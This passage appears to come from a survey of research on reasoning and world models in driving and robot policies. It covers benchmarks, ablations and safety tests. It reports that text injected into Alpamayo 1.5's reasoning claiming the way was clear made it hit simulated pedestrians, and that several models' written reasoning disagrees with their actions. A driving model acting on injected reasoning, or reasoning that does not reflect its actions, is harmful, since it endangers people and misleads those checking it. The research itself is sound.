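NVIDIA ran the closed-loop test in AlpaSim, a simulator that rebuilds recorded streets in three dimensions so that the camera view changes as the car moves. The test used 75 scenarios of 20 seconds each, chosen because they involve many interactions with other road users.

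| Measure | Paths only | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Car left the road | 17% ± 3 | 11% ± 2 |
| Close encounters | 4% ± 3 | 3% ± 2 |
| Distance between incidents | 0.38 km ± 0.04 | 0.50 km ± 0.08 |
| Same, counting only close encounters that were the car's fault | 0.86 km ± 0.11 | 0.87 km ± 0.18 |

In the original version of the paper, 17% and 11% are the rates at which the car left the road, though some accounts give them as the rates of close encounters. NVIDIA's summary of *Alpamayo-R1* is consistent with the paper, giving a 35% reduction for leaving the road and 25% for close encounters. Out of 75 scenarios, the drop from 17% to 11% is four or five scenarios, and the drop from 4% to 3% in close encounters is less than one. The test is decent evidence that reasoning helped the car stay on the road, but it provides very little evidence about whether reasoning prevents collisions.

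Other road users in the simulator also follow their recorded movements whatever the self-driving car does, so a car that sensibly slows down may be hit from behind by a driver who would have braked in real life.

Reasoning increased the time per decision from 29 to 99 milliseconds on a powerful workstation graphics card. A car moving at 13 m/s would travel about 0.9 metres in the extra 70 milliseconds, compared with about 60 metres while waiting for a large general-purpose model. The delay is short because the reasoning text is only about 40 tokens long.

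More ordinary improvements had effects of a similar size. In separate open-loop tests, increasing the model from half a billion to 7 billion parameters reduced the error by 11%. Increasing the training data from 100,000 clips to 500,000 reduced it by about 13%.

NVIDIA's baseline was not trained on written reasoning and did not write any, so the ablation can't separate the benefit of training on reasoning from the benefit of writing it. In experiments with robot arms, much of the benefit came from training with written reasoning and remained when the robot didn't write any.

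### The gain that remains without the text

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for cars in *nuReasoning*. Their dataset contains 20,000 clips, each 20 seconds long, of rare or difficult events from vehicles that the driverless-car company Motional operated in four American cities. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro picked out candidates, and human experts confirmed 82% of them. An event qualified only if it changed how the car drove, so a stop sign on a billboard that a car rightly drove past would not count.

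The clips have three kinds of reasoning label. Spatial labels describe where things are and how they are moving. Decision labels explain what the car did. Counterfactual labels say whether some other action would have been safe, unsafe or merely worse. The researchers trained versions of one model, nuVLA, with different combinations of labels, and switched off its text output for the tests. The score runs from 0 to 100:

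| Reasoning labels in training | Planning score | Average path error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 65.0 | 1.94 m |
| Spatial | 70.6 | 1.60 m |
| Decision | 70.9 | 1.68 m |
| Decision and counterfactual | 72.0 | 1.61 m |
| All three | 73.1 | 1.56 m |

For each clip, the planning score is

no collision × stays on the road × (0.3 × progress + 0.2 × comfort + 0.5 × resemblance to the human driver).

A rough calculation from the average sub-scores suggests that about half of the eight-point gain came from fewer collisions and departures from the road. Most of the rest came from driving more like the person in the recording.

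The researchers also trained a version that wrote out its decision and reasons before planning a path. It scored 70.2, compared with 70.9 for the version that had learned from the same kind of label but wrote nothing. Writing increased the time per decision from 0.2 to 1.7 seconds, and a car moving at 13 m/s travels about 20 metres in that extra time.

The scenes in these open-loop tests are rare on the road, but the model had trained on 17,000 clips selected in the same way, and roadworks were especially common among them. Limiting roadworks to a fifth of the training data lowered the full model's score from 73.1 to 68.1, which erased more than half of the gain from the reasoning labels. The limit also reduced the total amount of data, so the loss isn't entirely due to having fewer roadworks. Still, it supports the view that experience of a situation matters even for a model that has learned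 from reasoning.

Scenes from a different source would be a fairer test of generalisation. Huang and colleagues tested their full model on NAVSIM, a widely used set of recorded driving scenes, without training it on them. It scored 72.7, compared with 82.0 for a model trained on NAVSIM. But they report no NAVSIM score for a model trained on the same clips as the full model but without reasoning labels, so it's unclear whether the labels helped there.

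### Comparing the words with the path

If a car drives no better when it writes out its reasoning, it may not be acting on that reasoning. Wagner, Taş and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*. They used KITScenes LongTail, a dataset of a thousand nine-second scenes recorded in and around three German cities and the Black Forest. The scenes include road closures, accidents, roadworks, bad weather, night driving and overtaking at over 100 km/h.

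Each model describes four upcoming actions in writing, one for steering and one for speed over the next three seconds, and another of each for the two seconds after that. A small language model converts each description into an embedding and matches it to the nearest entry on a list of standard actions, such as slowing down. Rules assign actions from the same list to the planned path. The words and path fully agree if all four actions match.

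By this measure, they disagreed in 50% to 97% of scenes, depending on the model. The researchers also scored each path from 0 to 10. A path like the human driver's can get 10, a sensible path that ignores the route instruction gets about 4, and a crash gets 0.

| Model | All four actions agree | Average agreement per action | Score of planned path | Score when carrying out the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
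| Cosmos-Reason2 | 50% | 67% | 3.65 | 4.01 |
| OneVL | 39% | 77% | 3.91 | 4.42 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 39% | 73% | 4.05 | 4.10 |
| AutoVLA | 29% | 59% | 3.13 | 3.90 |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 16% | 61% | 4.69 | 4.30 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 14% | 56% | 5.06 | 4.69 |
| Molmo2-ER | 3% | 50% | 2.15 | 3.49 |

The headline figure is high partly because all four actions must match. If each action matched 77% of the time, independently of the others, all four would match only about 35% of the time. But the averages for single actions are also poor. Repeating the test with general-purpose models reasoning in Spanish and Chinese gave similar results.

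Wagner and colleagues tested whether the words or the path were at fault by using a simple model of a car's motion to carry out the written actions. For eight of the ten models tested, this gave better paths than the models' own. The researchers describe this as a good planner behind a bad decoder, because the written plan was better than the path the model produced.

However, the researchers had tuned the motion model on human driving from the same dataset, whereas the general-purpose models had no special training in drawing paths. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the motion model's ability to turn "slow down" into a realistic amount of braking, rather than from the written reasoning.

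The two exceptions were Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, which planned the best paths but did worse when made to follow their own written reasoning. Short descriptions of actions leave out a lot of detail. Even the human driver's actions scored only 5.93 after the researchers reduced them to the standard list and put them through the motion model. Part of the Alpamayo models' drop in score may therefore come from this conversion rather than from bad reasoning.

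Wagner and colleagues found much less agreement within Alpamayo's output than the 83% to 85% that NVIDIA reported, but the two tests differed. NVIDIA tested an earlier, smaller model on its own data, with rules that it had also used as a reward in training. Wagner and colleagues used new data and required two sets of actions to match in sequence.

The researchers also hid the reasoning from the part of each Alpamayo model that generates the path. The scores rose slightly, from 4.69 to 4.81 for Alpamayo 1.5 and from 5.06 to 5.10 for Alpamayo 2. When they made the reasoning so random that it was nonsense, the paths got only moderately worse. Both models still outscored two older driving systems without reasoning (3.29 and 3.52). If hiding the reasoning does no harm, this advantage must come from something else, such as more data, a stronger VLM or what the model learned from reasoning labels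 during training.

This test was also open-loop, although its scores correlate moderately with closed-loop scores (0.59, where 1 would be a perfect correlation). The written text may not reflect how the model reached its decision, so the measure can show only whether two outputs agree.

Results for the Alpamayo models vary a lot between tests. On nuReasoning, Alpamayo 1.5 scored 50.5 without training on the dataset. Two older systems without reasoning scored higher, at 55.7 and 57.9, but had trained on it. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which introduces a competing model, reports closed-loop simulations in which Alpamayo 1.5 had close encounters in 37% of runs and was at fault in 11%. None of these comparisons includes the same model trained without reasoning.

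### Replacing the words

A model's written reasoning may match its planned path without having influenced it, because the model could have derived both from the same image. Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for influence in *VLADriveBench* by replacing a model's reasoning and keeping everything else the same. As a check on the method, they also removed each model's own text and put it back, which left the planned paths unchanged.

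Researchers gave Alpamayo 1.5 text about a nonexistent obstacle on an empty road in the CARLA simulator. In closed-loop runs lasting 5.9 seconds, the car travelled about 15 metres less than usual when the text mentioned a pedestrian and 20 metres less when it mentioned a car. Alpamayo-R1's planned paths changed in the same direction, but only a third to a fifth as strongly. The researchers credit the difference to extra reinforcement learning that linked Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning to its actions, but the newer model also had a stronger VLM and more training data.

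In an older model, ORION, the driving matched the written reasoning more consistently than in Alpamayo as the car approached obstacles and lights. ORION's text did influence its driving, but apparently not through its meaning. When Nguyen and colleagues shuffled the words of one piece of text that had made ORION plan a shorter path, the effect was almost the same. Replacing the text with the word "depicts" over and over nearly doubled the effect.

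ORION often described things that weren't in the image. In scenes with a pedestrian in its lane, it mentioned nonexistent objects about 60% to 72% of the time until the car was within ten metres of the pedestrian. When it mentioned a red light close ahead, it named the colour correctly only 54% of the time, compared with 87% for Alpamayo 1.5.

The closer link between Alpamayo 1.5's words and its driving also means that false reasoning can make it drive dangerously. The researchers placed obstacles on a simulated road, and the car stopped for all of them when it used its own reasoning. When they inserted text saying that the way was clear, it hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three out of four. It still stopped every time for a car blocking the lane.

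These findings seem to conflict with the German tests, in which the reasoning hardly mattered. CARLA's images look unlike the real streets on which Alpamayo trained, which may explain the difference. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the unfamiliar images weakened the model's vision and made it rely more on the text, so they treat the measured effect as an upper limit.

Written reasoning may matter most when a scene looks unfamiliar, but unfamiliar images can also make the reasoning worse. On a quiet simulated suburban road, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote about speed bumps and animals that didn't exist and got stuck in all four trials. When the researchers replaced its reasoning with an instruction to accelerate, it finished the route every time.

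### Changing what the camera shows

Researchers can also leave the model unchanged and alter the image, to test whether the model uses it. In *ReactBench-AD*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) inserted a pedestrian or a stationary car into real recordings, directly in the path the human driver had taken. They changed only the pixels of the object and its shadow, so any change in a model's plan must come from the object. The car making the recording was travelling at 5 to 40 km/h and would have reached the object in half a second to two seconds.

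In the vast majority of scenes with an inserted pedestrian, the Alpamayo models' text mentioned the pedestrian and called for slowing down or stopping. But in most cases the path didn't slow enough to avoid a collision. The best result was for Alpamayo 1.5, on NVIDIA's own kind of recordings with a standing pedestrian two seconds away, and even then 62% of its paths were unsafe. Excluding cases where hard braking could not have prevented a collision barely changed how much the models' reactions helped.

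Two other driving VLAs, AutoVLA and ReCogDrive, wrote no useful reasoning in these tests and barely reacted to pedestrians. They avoided at most one percentage point more collisions with pedestrians than if they had ignored them. AutoVLA's path changed by less than 5 centimetres on average in about a third of the scenes with a crossing pedestrian.

The researchers then swapped the reasoning between the original and edited versions of each scene. The Alpamayo models planned safer paths when the object was in the image than when it was only in the text. When the object was visible, the right text helped further. But both models still collided in most cases, even when given an explicit instruction to stop immediately. This suggests the main fault was in how the models turned their reasoning into braking.

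When the inserted car was stationary, the reasoning itself was often wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 described the car as stationary in only 33% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in only 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 most often wrote that it should keep its distance, as it would behind moving traffic. Theodoridis and colleagues suggest that the models had learned in training to treat the vehicle ahead as moving.

An open-loop test might exaggerate these failures, since a real car can plan again as it gets closer. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, using a driving VLA in closed-loop simulation. They added a stationary vehicle to 24 reconstructed real scenes and let the model keep replanning. Front collisions rose from about one run in four to about four in five. Of 18 scenes the model had driven cleanly before, 13 ended in a collision once the vehicle was added.

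An open-loop test also compared places the model had seen with new ones that differed in both layout and appearance. The planned path hit the obstacle 58% of the time at familiar sites and 65% at new ones. Most of the failures therefore had little to do with the place being unfamiliar. A blocked road is a simple hazard that the model could describe, yet it often failed to brake for one even on streets it had seen.

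### Teaching a model to brake

One explanation is that ordinary driving data contains very little emergency braking. Theodoridis and colleagues tested released versions of ReCogDrive from three successive training stages, inserting objects two seconds away at low speed. When the object was a stationary car, the model's reaction reduced the rate of unsafe outcomes by about 10 percentage points after the first stage, 5 after the second and 3 after the third. Its score for ordinary driving rose at each stage, from 84.1 to 90.8. The design of the path generator also changed between the first two stages, so training may not explain the whole decline.

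The researchers then trained ReCogDrive to brake. For each edited scene, they kept the human driver's route but changed the speed so that the car would stop one metre before the object. If the car is moving at speed v and has a distance d in which to stop, the braking it needs is

v² / (2d),

and the researchers capped this at 8 m/s², about the limit for a car on a dry road. At 10 m/s with 15 metres to spare, for example, the target is about 3.3 m/s². A third of the training scenes had an object in the way. Another third had the same kinds of object harmlessly off to the side, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake at any sign of editing. The rest were ordinary.

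The training changed only the path generator and left the VLM as it was. After this short training, the model's reactions reduced unsafe outcomes by 41.4 percentage points across all the warning times, compared with 0.5 points before. Its score for ordinary driving fell only from 86.2 to 86.0.

The training scenes contained inserted people and cars but no inserted animals. When the researchers put animals in the road, the model's reactions prevented 28.1 points of unsafe outcomes, compared with 0.1 before. They also tested the model on unedited images of real stationary vehicles, changing only the speed they reported to it. The share of safe paths rose from 6.8% to 54.2%. These tests were all open-loop, but they are good evidence that the model learned something more general than braking for the objects in its training scenes.

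ReCogDrive did this without writing any reasoning. Its VLM had apparently already detected the obstacle, and the path generator had to learn how to respond. Theodoridis and colleagues argue that unusual situations are endless in number but call for a fairly small set of behaviours, which engineers can teach directly.

Braking is an easy case for this argument because the car doesn't have to understand what is in the road. When a worker waves cars through a red light, the car only has to drive normally, and the hard part is working out that this is allowed. None of these experiments isolates that kind of decision.

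## Experiments with world models on robots

A robot can also use a world model to plan ahead without words. Roboticists use world models in three ways. First, a robot can predict the results of many candidate actions and carry out the best one. Second, a world action model (WAM) can generate the robot's movements together with a short video of the predicted future. Third, engineers can run a world model separately from the robot to generate rare events for a policy to practise on.

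The first two uses require the model to make sensible predictions about situations that were not in its training data, while the third requires someone to think of those situations beforehand.

### Choosing an action by predicting its result

*V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) trained a world model for robot arms in two stages. The researchers first hid parts of each clip in more than a million hours of internet video and trained a network, the encoder, to predict the features of the hidden parts. Features are lists of numbers that summarise what is in each patch of an image. The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a smaller predictor on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The predictor takes the features of the current image and a movement of the arm, and outputs the features of the next image.

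To set the robot a task, a person gives it a photograph of the finished result. The robot then goes through a loop:

1. The encoder converts the photograph and the current camera image into features.
2. The planner draws a batch of random action sequences.
3. The predictor works out where each sequence would lead, feeding each predicted step back in to get the next.
4. The planner measures how far each predicted result is from the goal.
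5. It keeps the best sequences, draws new ones that resemble them, and repeats steps 3 and 4 several times.
6. The arm carries out the best sequence, or just the start of it, and the loop begins again with a new camera image.

The search in steps 2 to 5 is the cross-entropy method, which *Visuo-Tactile World Models* (2026) also uses for a robot with a sense of touch.

Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *RoboJEPA*, describe a larger successor to V-JEPA 2. Their planner looks for the action sequence with the smallest

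distance = Σ |predicted feature − goal feature|,

where the sum runs over all the features at the end of the sequence. Suppose there were only three features, with goal values of 4, 1 and 0. If the model predicts that one sequence will end at 3, 1 and 1, its distance is 1 + 0 + 1 = 2. If another would end at 1, 2 and 0, its distance is 3 + 1 + 0 = 4, so the arm carries out the first.

Robot arms using V-JEPA 2 picked up and moved objects in two laboratories, although the researchers had collected no data in either laboratory and had not trained the model on those tasks. Nobody had to demonstrate the movements, but people supplied pictures of the goal and, where needed, of the intermediate steps. A robot in an unusual situation would have to work out the goal and the steps for itself.

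A small distance doesn't guarantee a good plan either. An empty gripper hovering over a plate may look much like one that has just put a cup down. *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* (2026) keeps V-JEPA 2's encoder but replaces the distance with a learned score of how well a plan fits the goal. On a real arm, this method completed 85 of 100 attempts, 20 at each of five tasks. A predictor trained on the same data but using the distance completed 60. The researchers had fine-tuned both on 200 recordings from that arm, so the test measures planning more than the ability to handle unfamiliar situations.

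Better predictions seem to produce better plans. Zholus and colleagues trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on recordings from 12 types of robot. As they used more computing power in training, prediction error fell smoothly and planning success rose. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters reliably kept the gripper closed after grasping something. Smaller models often opened it and dropped the object.

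The curve may not hold for unusual scenes, because Zholus and colleagues measured prediction error on recordings held back from two collections that also supplied some of the training data.

### Features or pixels

Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer and co-author of *V-JEPA 2*, has argued since 2022 for predicting features instead of pixels. Much of what a camera records is both unpredictable and irrelevant, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, and a model that predicts pixels puts much of its effort into such details. Assran and colleagues argue that a model that predicts features can concentrate on what is predictable, such as the path of a moving object, and ignore the rest.

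Something can be hard to predict and still matter. A wisp of smoke over a pan is about as unpredictable as a leaf, but if the encoder discards it, planning cannot recover it. Assran and colleagues accept that their model's abilities depend on what its features capture. The choice of encoder also mattered in *RoboJEPA*, where larger predictors improved in a regular way with a newer encoder but not with V-JEPA 2's original one.

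Sergey Levine raised a more general doubt in a 2025 essay. He pointed out that video seems to contain far more information about the physical world than text does, yet language models had learned to solve new problems and video models had not. He suspects that language models do well because people's writing records the results of their thinking. If so, a model could learn from video how things move without learning how to act in response.

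Levine's company, Physical Intelligence, does use predicted images, but for a narrower purpose. In its shirt-folding experiment, a predicted image of the next milestone could transfer knowledge from one robot to another, because a half-folded shirt looks much the same whichever robot folded it. The company had already trained other robots to fold laundry, so the experiment shows a familiar plan carrying over to an unfamiliar body. It doesn't show whether a robot can form a new plan for a familiar body, which is what it needs after a surprise.

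### Predicting the video and the movement together

Searching through candidate actions takes many predictions for every movement. A world action model (WAM) avoids the search by generating a video of the future and the robot's movements together. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (Ye, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter WAM from NVIDIA. The researchers started with Wan2.1, a diffusion model that turns a still image into a video. They trained it further on robot recordings so that it generates a short video and the matching movements by removing noise from both at the same time.

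Each prediction covers 1.6 seconds. After the robot moves, real camera images replace the predicted ones, which keeps errors from compounding. The original version took 5.7 seconds per prediction, too long to control an arm. Faster software, two data-centre chips and a version that needs only one round of noise removal cut this to 0.15 seconds, or about seven predictions a second. The one-round version made less progress at clearing a table, 74% compared with 83%, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance.

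The main training data was about 500 hours of people operating a two-armed robot by remote control in 22 places, including homes, shops and restaurants. The researchers retired each task after 50 recorded episodes, so the operators had to keep inventing new ones. The tests took place in a different part of the world with different objects. They included ten tasks from the training data and ten absent from it, such as ironing and untying shoelaces, with eight attempts at each. The researchers also trained a separate model for a single arm on DROID, a public dataset, and tried it twice on each of 20 new tasks.

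| Test | DreamZero | Best VLA |
|---|---|---|
| Two arms, familiar tasks, progress | 62.2% | 27.4% |
| Two arms, new tasks, progress | 39.5% | 16.3% |
| One arm, new tasks, progress | 49% | 33% |
| One arm, new tasks, complete success | 22.5% | 12.5% |

On the two-armed robot, DreamZero made more than twice as much progress as the best VLA, using a score that includes partial credit for unfinished tasks. Ye and colleagues also counted complete successes on the single-armed robot, where DreamZero finished 9 of 40 attempts and the best VLA finished 5.

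The VLAs in the table had already trained on thousands of hours of other robot data, which may have included some of the "new" tasks. VLAs that learned only from the same 500 hours as DreamZero made less than 1% progress on those tasks. Size doesn't explain the gap, because VLAs enlarged to 14 billion parameters still made no progress in a smaller test on easy tasks. But DreamZero had also learned from internet video, where ironing and shoelaces are common, while the VLAs had started from still images and text. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of DreamZero's advantage comes from those videos and how much comes from predicting the future as it works.

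More varied experience helped too. In the smaller test, DreamZero made 50% progress after training on 500 hours of varied data and 33% after 500 hours of repetitive data. When the researchers added 12 minutes of video of people doing nine of the new tasks, progress on those tasks rose from 38% to 54%.

In the self-driving experiments, a model's written plan often didn't match its path, but DreamZero's movements closely follow its predicted video. Most of its failures begin with a mistake in the video. When asked to draw a line on a whiteboard, it generated a video in which one hand passed the marker to the other, and the robot then did the same. In another task, the robot needed to open an oven before picking up some bread. The video showed it picking up the bread first, and the robot got stuck at the oven door with the bread in its gripper.

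### Does the robot have to look ahead while it works?

Generating video is slow, so some developers train a WAM to predict the future but skip the prediction when the robot is working, and have reported little loss in performance. Similarly, much of the benefit of written notes came from training and remained when the arm wrote none.

In *What Makes World Action Models Generalize?*, Zhou, Ni and colleagues (2026) tested this with two closely matched models. Both have a 5-billion-parameter video network and a 1-billion-parameter action network, and they learned from the same data with the same training budget. As the robot works, one model's action network can read the video network's representation of the future, while the other's can read only the representation of the current image.

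On familiar LIBERO tasks, the two were almost equal, at 97.8% and 96.9%. The researchers then changed the scenes, cut the training demonstrations from 40–50 per task to 10, and withheld whole groups of tasks. They tested the withheld tasks once with no data from those tasks and once after training the video network on recordings of them without the movement data. The last column of the table shows results for a third model, Simple-WAM, which they designed after the first results.

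| Test | Full prediction | No prediction | Simple-WAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed scenes | 67.7% | 53.8% | 79.5% |
| Ten demonstrations per task | 97.0% | 88.5% | 97.2% |
| New tasks, never watched | 6.3% | 2.1% | 10.1% |
| New tasks, watched on video | 69.9% | 5.9% | 73.6% |
| Time per prediction | 287 ms | 62 ms | 75 ms |

Looking ahead helped little on familiar tasks but a lot on unfamiliar ones. Earlier researchers who saw no drop in performance without it had mostly tested on familiar tasks, so they could easily have missed its benefit.

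Zhou and colleagues next tested how much of the future the robot has to generate. The full model removes noise from its video in ten rounds. Without retraining, they stopped the video network after fewer rounds and gave its unfinished output to the action network. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the model with a single round beat the model without prediction by 26 points in changed scenes and by 90 points on tasks it had watched. The other nine rounds added less than two points on any test and slightly lowered the score in changed scenes.

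In that first round, the video network's input for the future is pure noise, so there is no recognisable picture of the future yet. But to start removing the noise, the network presumably has to make a rough prediction of what will happen. The action network seems to use this prediction and to have little need for the finished video.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the benefit. Replacing the noise with zeros or learned placeholders cut success by 22 to 28 points in changed scenes, and from 97% to about 10% on tasks watched on video. Zhou and colleagues think this is because the video network was trained on noisy videos and never on the substitutes.

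Simple-WAM uses only the first round and spends about half its training on inputs of pure noise. It outperformed full prediction in changed scenes and ran almost four times as fast. An unfamiliar camera angle or background can spoil a generated video, and the researchers suggest that Simple-WAM avoids this because it never generates one.

On a real two-armed robot, all three models were within 2.3 points of each other on four familiar tasks. When the lighting, layout or background changed, Simple-WAM succeeded 69% of the time and the model without prediction 25%. On a new task, storing objects in a given order, Simple-WAM succeeded 2% of the time before training on video of the task and 88% afterwards. The model without prediction reached only 10% with the video.

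This is stronger evidence that looking ahead helps than any of the experiments provide for writing notes, because the models being compared are so similar. They still differ in training as well as in operation, since the action network that can't read the predicted future never learned to use it. The video network is also fairly small, and the researchers don't know whether the result holds for larger models or for ones with extensive robot training.

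Training on more robot data may be a substitute for looking ahead when only the scene changes. The VLA π0.5, which had far more robot data than Simple-WAM and doesn't generate video, scored higher in the changed scenes, at 84.4%. Looking ahead barely helped with tasks that the robot had neither practised nor watched. Simple-WAM scored a poor 10% on these tasks, and this result is the closest to the original proposal because nobody will have a video of the right response to a truly unprecedented event.

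### Better videos, demonstrations and drawn movements

A better video model should help if most failures begin with the wrong video. In *Video Prediction Policy 2*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) gave several models 50 pictures of robot scenes, each with an instruction, and asked for a video of the robot carrying it out. Wan2.1, the model DreamZero started from, followed 4% of the instructions, according to an automatic grader. After the researchers trained it on a large collection of manipulation videos with detailed captions, it followed 90%. Wan2.1 had apparently learned very little from general internet video about what a robot should do next.

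VPP2, a WAM, predicts eight seconds ahead and takes about 0.22 seconds to produce each set of movements. It succeeded 58.5% of the time on ten categories of task with a real two-armed robot, without fine-tuning for any of them. π0.5 succeeded 40.0% of the time after training on the same robot's data, and Fast-WAM, which doesn't predict the future at run time, succeeded 20.5% of the time.

VPP2 also did much better than other policies on altered versions of LIBERO. All the policies were trained only on the standard tasks. The table's middle column shows results on tests that move the objects or change the task, and the last column shows results on tests that recombine familiar objects, layouts and goals.

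| Policy | Standard tasks | Moved or changed | Recombined |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPP2 | 98.8% | 45.0% | 63.9% |
| π0.5, a VLA | 96.9% | 11.0% | 26.8% |
| Cosmos-Policy, a WAM | 98.5% | not tested | 10.5% |
| Fast-WAM | 97.6% | not tested | 9.4% |
| DiT4DiT, a WAM | 98.6% | not tested | 6.4% |

Three of the four WAMs did worse than the VLA on recombined tasks, so predicting video does not guarantee generalisation. Guo and colleagues attribute VPP2's advantage to its detailed captions and to training on complete actions instead of fixed-length clips.

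The researchers also tried adding a VLM that chooses the next step in words. On five groups of simulated tasks, with 50 attempts at each, average success rose from 27.6% to 57.6%. Success at tic-tac-toe rose from zero to 38%. This fits Levine's view that words suit the structure of a task and images suit movement. However, the researchers had also retrained the policy on demonstrations split into steps, which may explain some of the improvement.

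Another way to get the right prediction is to show the robot what to do. *Zero-WAM* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that takes a video of a human doing a task and predicts how the robot would do it. Videos of people rarely come with matching robot recordings, so the researchers used AI to turn robot recordings into 74,200 videos of human hands doing the same things.

In simulation, Zero-WAM was trained on 43 tasks and tested on seven others, with 300 attempts at each. It succeeded 47.0% of the time, compared with 17.5% for LingBot-VA, a WAM that received written instructions. Zero-WAM's extra training explains part of the gap. Even without large-scale robot training, adding the human videos raised success from 11.0% to 36.4%.

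In 30 attempts at each task on a real robot, Zero-WAM put objects into containers 16 times and LingBot-VA 13 times. Zero-WAM moved three objects in the right order 10 times and LingBot-VA 3 times. Zero-WAM inserted two table legs into the correct holes 5 times, and LingBot-VA never did. All these tests used new combinations of objects, orders or holes. The results are useful for teaching a robot a new job, but a person has to know what the robot should do and have time to demonstrate it.

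Robots also differ in their joints and controls, so it is hard to turn one model's predictions into another robot's movements. In *Action Images*, Zhen, Gao and colleagues (2026) get round this by drawing the movements in a second video. Coloured dots mark the gripper's position and the direction it faces, and the background shade shows how far it is open. Software compares two camera views to turn the dots back into positions in space. A video model can then act as a policy without a separate action network.

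The researchers tested this on a real arm that was missing from the training data, in a new place with new objects. It closed a drawer 45% of the time, placed a cup 40%, picked up an unfamiliar toy 20%, picked up a tissue 15% and closed a box 10%. The average success rate was 26%, compared with 5% for the best competing method. The rates for individual tasks are all multiples of 5%, which suggests about 20 attempts per task. π0.5 averaged 1% here but 40% in VPP2's tests, where it had trained on data from the same kind of robot, so performance depends heavily on whether a policy has trained on that kind of robot.

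Zhen and colleagues generated each plan once, and the arm then carried it out without any new observations. If the cup had moved, the arm would have reached for its old position.

### Contact, cost and missed surprises

A video shows forces only indirectly, such as the weight of a closed bottle or the strength of a gripper's hold. Ye and colleagues expect DreamZero to struggle with tasks that need sub-centimetre precision, such as inserting a key, and Zero-WAM's poor results with the table legs suggest a similar difficulty. *Visuo-Tactile World Models* gives the model touch readings as well as images, which should improve its predictions of contact. But its planner still judges each plan by how closely the predicted view matches the goal, so a plan that squeezes an object much too hard could score well.

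World models also need a lot of computing power. DreamZero needs two data-centre chips to make seven predictions a second, while some VLAs make more than 20 on an ordinary graphics card. The planner in *Planning as Likelihood Evaluation* takes 1.2 seconds each time it runs, in which a car at 13 m/s would travel about 16 metres. *Action Images* cut its time per plan from 49 seconds on one data-centre chip to 2.3 seconds with eight chips and some shortcuts. Simple-WAM takes only 75 milliseconds on a consumer graphics card, which suggests that the need for computing power may be the easiest of these problems to solve.

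The fastest models don't look very far ahead. DreamZero predicts 1.6 seconds ahead and remembers about the last six seconds. Ye and colleagues describe it as mainly a System 1 model, meaning one that reacts quickly rather than deliberating, and say it would need a slower planner for long tasks.

A world model could also help a robot notice that something is wrong. If the model predicts that a bottle will rise with the gripper and the next image shows it still on the table, the mismatch suggests something unexpected, perhaps an unusually heavy bottle. Comparing predicted and real images could therefore detect new physics that no camera could reveal beforehand. DreamZero doesn't make this comparison, and discards the predicted images when the real ones arrive. The comparison would also raise false alarms whenever the model predicted badly, which currently happens often.

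### Generating rare events for training

A world model that is too slow for a moving car can still be useful in a simulator. In February 2026, Waymo announced the Waymo World Model for simulation. It adapts Genie 3, a general-purpose world model from Google DeepMind, to generate streets as the car's cameras and lidar would record them. Engineers can describe the scene they want in words. Waymo's examples include a tornado and an encounter with an elephant, events that no fleet could record often enough to learn from.

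This gives a car more experience, so that it doesn't have to reason through the event on the road. The braking experiment by Theodoridis and colleagues suggests that this approach can work, since practice with inserted people and cars also taught a model to brake for animals.

However, the generated events have to be accurate in the ways that affect what the robot should do. A world model trained mostly on ordinary traffic may generate an elephant that looks realistic but reacts wrongly to an approaching car. A policy trained on such scenes would learn to handle behaviour that differs from a real elephant's.

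Engineers also have to decide which events to generate. Suppose there are a thousand kinds of rare event, each of which occurs once in a million miles, and the engineers think of 900. Together, the other hundred kinds will still occur once every 10,000 miles on average, so a fleet that drives 200 million miles will meet about 20,000 of them. Engineers can extend the list with incident reports, or by having software search for scenes in which the policy fails. But reports cover only what has already happened, and a search can find only scenes that the world model can generate. Firefighters and tow-truck drivers could probably add cases that both methods would miss.

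A generated scene also doesn't come with the right response. A simulator can easily detect a collision with an elephant, but if there is a tornado ahead of the car, someone has to decide whether the car should turn round, pull over or let its passengers out. That decision becomes part of what the car learns.

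## Benchmarks of finished robot systems

An ablation isolates one component, whereas a benchmark tests whole systems on the same tasks. A benchmark can show which system copes best with a given change, but rarely why, because different teams have usually built the systems from different data, networks and cameras. *RoboSeed* (2026), an evaluation of VLAs and WAMs, warns that its comparison of changed scenes does not establish causes.

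The more a benchmark's test cases differ from the training cases, the better it measures how robots handle unusual situations. In LIBERO, the most popular robot-arm benchmark, the two sets of cases are very similar.

### Familiar tasks with something changed

The standard LIBERO test uses the same instructions, objects, backgrounds and goals as its training demonstrations. Only the objects' starting positions differ, and *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that these differences are too small to see. A policy could score over 90% by repeating the movements it learned in training.

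The researchers checked whether policies were doing this by making changes that should have altered the robot's behaviour. One task is to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup. When they took the bottle away, the gripper went to its usual place and closed on air. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the robot still picked up the dressing.

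OpenVLA and π0 failed every time once an object was more than 0.2 units from its usual place in the simulator's coordinates, and π0.5 did so beyond about 0.4. Combining two familiar tasks also caused failure. A policy could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on, but it consistently failed when given both tasks in a single instruction.

The rules "pick up the salad dressing" and "close the gripper at this spot" both fit every demonstration. The standard test can't show which one the robot learned, because the dressing is always at that spot.

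*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies on seven milder kinds of change. The table gives success rates for three of them.

| Change | OpenVLA | π0 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|
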